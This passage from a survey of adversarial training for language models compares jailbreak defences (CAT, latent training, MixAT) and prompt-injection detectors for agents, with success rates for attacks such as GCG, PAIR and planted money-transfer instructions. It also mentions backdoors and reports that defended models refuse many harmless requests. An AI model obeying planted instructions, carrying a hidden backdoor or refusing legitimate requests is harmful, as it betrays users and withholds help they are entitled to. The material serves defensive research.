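In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) tested CAT on six models with six attacks. ER-CAT is their own variant of CAT. In the table, helpfulness is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length.

| Model | GCG success, before → after CAT | PAIR success, before → after CAT | Helpfulness, original | Helpfulness, CAT | Helpfulness, ER-CAT |
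|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

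CAT's training used no text from either attack, so robustness to shifted vectors carried over to text. But every model became less helpful, and Mistral lost most of its helpfulness.

Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why training on vectors protects against text. They study a simplified transformer that receives N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker can alter the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding shifts of up to ε, the model's expected error under attack is at most:

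O((1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1)

The σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. A larger ε lowers the bound, so training on shifted embeddings should help against attacks on the inputs themselves.

This is limited support, because lowering an upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself falls. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, a very large ε also shrinks every prediction towards zero if the embedding matrix stays the same. An attacker can't change the output of a model that always predicts zero, but such a model is useless, as is a chatbot that refuses every request.

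The bound is also lower when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so ER-CAT adds a penalty for differences between them. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral more helpful but protected them slightly less against most attacks, and it made Llama 3.1 less helpful. However, Fu and Wang gave the safety part of the loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. The lower weight alone could explain the gains in helpfulness, especially since changing the size of the new penalty had no consistent effect.

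### Changing the model's inner activations

Latent adversarial training makes its changes deeper in the network. As a request passes through the layers, the model represents it as vectors called activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues expected these to represent harmful behaviour more abstractly than the input does. If f is the part of the model before the change and g the part after it, the attacker looks for the shift that makes the harmful answer ŷ most likely:

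min_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ)

The trainer then adjusts the parameters to make the refusal y likely despite the shift:

min_θ L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues shifted the activations at four layers at once, with a separate limit for each. They changed only the positions that hold the request, not those that hold the answer. They combined this with embedding shifts and ordinary refusal training, which raises the probability of refusals and lowers that of harmful answers without an attacker. These are their results for Llama 3 8B:

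| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and activation shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success with many examples of bad behaviour plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

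Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement, except against PAIR, which succeeded more often after refusal training. The shifts helped against all four attacks. On Llama 2, the combined method took nine times as much computation as refusal training, and R2D2 took about 6,600 times as much.

The result for harmless requests seems too favorable. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones and counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases. *MixAT* tested a Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch needless refusals. The model answered 63.6% of them, compared with 98.0% for the original model.

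Latent training may also help with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a case in which adversarial training on text strengthened a backdoor. They report that training on activations, without knowledge of the trigger, removed backdoors more effectively than the standard method alone.

### Mixing paraphrases and shifts

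Embedding shifts stay close to the original request, while a persuasive paraphrase can be a long way from it. MixAT therefore shifts the embeddings of paraphrases as well. The set of altered requests is:

N(x) = {x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

R(x) contains paraphrases of the harmful request x, made with 40 persuasion strategies. MixAT starts from a paraphrase in half of the training batches and from the plain request in the other half. It then finds the most damaging shift and trains the model with the same three aims as CAT.

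The table compares methods on Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeded, counting the plain request as one kind.

| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
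| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 and paraphrase training each protected models very well against the kind of attack used in training, but much less well against the kind the other method used. With either method, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests, so an average over attacks would have understated how exposed the models were. MixAT trained on PAP's paraphrases but not on GCG or PAIR, and it lowered the success rates of both GCG and PAIR.

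Combining a paraphrase and a shift in the same example worked better than alternating between them. A version that used only one of the two each time left 22.5% of requests open to some attack and answered only 47.2% of XSTest. Taking all the adversarial examples from the original model instead of the current one raised MixAT's worst-case rate on Llama 3 from 25.0% to 52.5%.

Training Zephyr with MixAT costs about $11, compared with $20 for CAT. Adding GCG strings raises the cost to $80, although they make up only a tenth of the training examples.

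The tests used 40 harmful requests, so a single request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. Another study, by Xhonneux and colleagues, reported almost the reverse of the table, with PAIR succeeding on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. PAIR's success rate depends on the attempts another language model makes and on the test settings, so neither ranking of the two defences is reliable.

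On newer models, MixAT caused many more needless refusals:

| Model | Any attack, before → after MixAT | XSTest requests answered, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0% → 25.0% | 98.0% → 40.0% | 60.8% → 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% → 15.0% | 99.2% → 40.4% | 77.7% → 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 47.2% | 81.1% → 80.7% |

All three models refused more than half of XSTest's harmless requests, while their MMLU scores barely changed. On Llama 3, Sheshadri and colleagues' released model was more vulnerable to attack than MixAT, at 40.0%, but it answered more harmless requests.

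A developer can adjust this balance after training. MixAT leaves the original parameters W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them, AB, so the developer can scale the addition by a factor λ:

W = W₀ + λAB

On Zephyr, values of λ between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. Values above 1 led to many more refusals.

### Are larger models more robust?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models of different sizes by adding optimised strings to their inputs. They mostly turned generative models into classifiers, which have a clear measure of success. Their Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

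Larger size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, probably because they had already been through safety training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* did not find that larger models were more robust when it compared models from five developers with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

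Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. Each round added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and the model trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total.

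Larger models were also more robust when the position of the attack string changed. After training on strings at the end of the text, they kept most of their robustness when the string came 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the string came at the start. Jia and Liang's retrained reading system had the same weakness.

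At every model size that Howe and colleagues tested, the attacker had the advantage in computation. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. The attacker needed more computation against larger models, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from classifiers and one compute-intensive form of adversarial training, and training with embedding shifts could reduce the computation needed for defence.

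Current commercial models are much harder to attack than the models in these experiments, but some attacks still succeed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful aims. Disguising the request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. Newer versions were not always more robust. The study tested finished products, so it can't show how much of their resistance came from adversarial training.

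### Detectors that screen the input

Another option is to leave the generative model unchanged and train a small classifier to check its input. This is useful for agents, which are models that use tools such as email and web search to carry out tasks. An attacker can plant an instruction to send money to the attacker's account, for example, in a web page or email, and the agent may obey it. A paraphrase of the instruction has to keep its purpose, so the problem is close to the original one of meaning-preserving attacks. Each sentence again has a correct label, malicious or harmless.

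In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) built a detector that deletes sentences it classifies as malicious before the agent reads them. It represents each sentence by two vectors: an encoding of the sentence alone, and the change the sentence makes to the encoding of the user's request and the whole document. The second vector adds context because an instruction to transfer money, for example, might be normal in answer to one request and suspicious in answer to another.

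They trained the detector on adversarial examples of two kinds, malicious instructions that a language model had paraphrased in seven styles, and small shifts of the sentence vectors. The loss is:

α · L_adv + (1 − α) · L_orig

L_adv is the loss on the adversarial examples, L_orig is the loss on the original ones, and α sets the balance between them. In the test, another language model rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds, using the result of each attempt against the defended agent. The agent used GPT-4o-mini. AgentDyn has longer and more complex tasks than AgentDojo. Each cell gives the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack, then the attack success rate.

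| α | AgentDojo, paraphrases | AgentDojo, vector shifts | AgentDyn, paraphrases | AgentDyn, vector shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 58.8% / 8.1% | 58.3% / 7.6% | 27.8% / 10.4% | 27.3% / 10.7% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% / 6.6% | 57.7% / 6.6% | 26.7% / 8.3% | 26.3% / 8.1% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% / 3.8% | 49.4% / 4.2% | 26.1% / 6.5% | 24.7% / 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% / 0.0% | 44.0% / 2.1% | 3.3% / 1.6% | 7.0% / 2.9% |

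Without a detector, the agent completed 65.8% of tasks on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time, and 46.7% on AgentDyn, where they succeeded 35.1% of the time. Most of the protection therefore came from the detector, and adversarial training lowered the remaining risk. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 roughly halved attack success on AgentDojo but also lowered task completion by 8 or 9 percentage points. At 0.05, the detector deleted so much useful text that the agent could complete almost none of AgentDyn's tasks.

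Vector shifts worked about as well as paraphrases. The best α depends on the agent's task. Adversarial training made attacks much less successful in banking tasks, with almost no downside. In software tasks on GitHub, it removed a lot of useful text and added little security.

The same experiments show that testing on a fixed set of attacks can overstate a detector's robustness. PIGuard, an existing detector, stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo, but 26.7% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt the wording. Before adversarial training, Liu and colleagues' detector also stopped every standard attack, but 8.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. A search longer than six rounds might find more wordings that get through.
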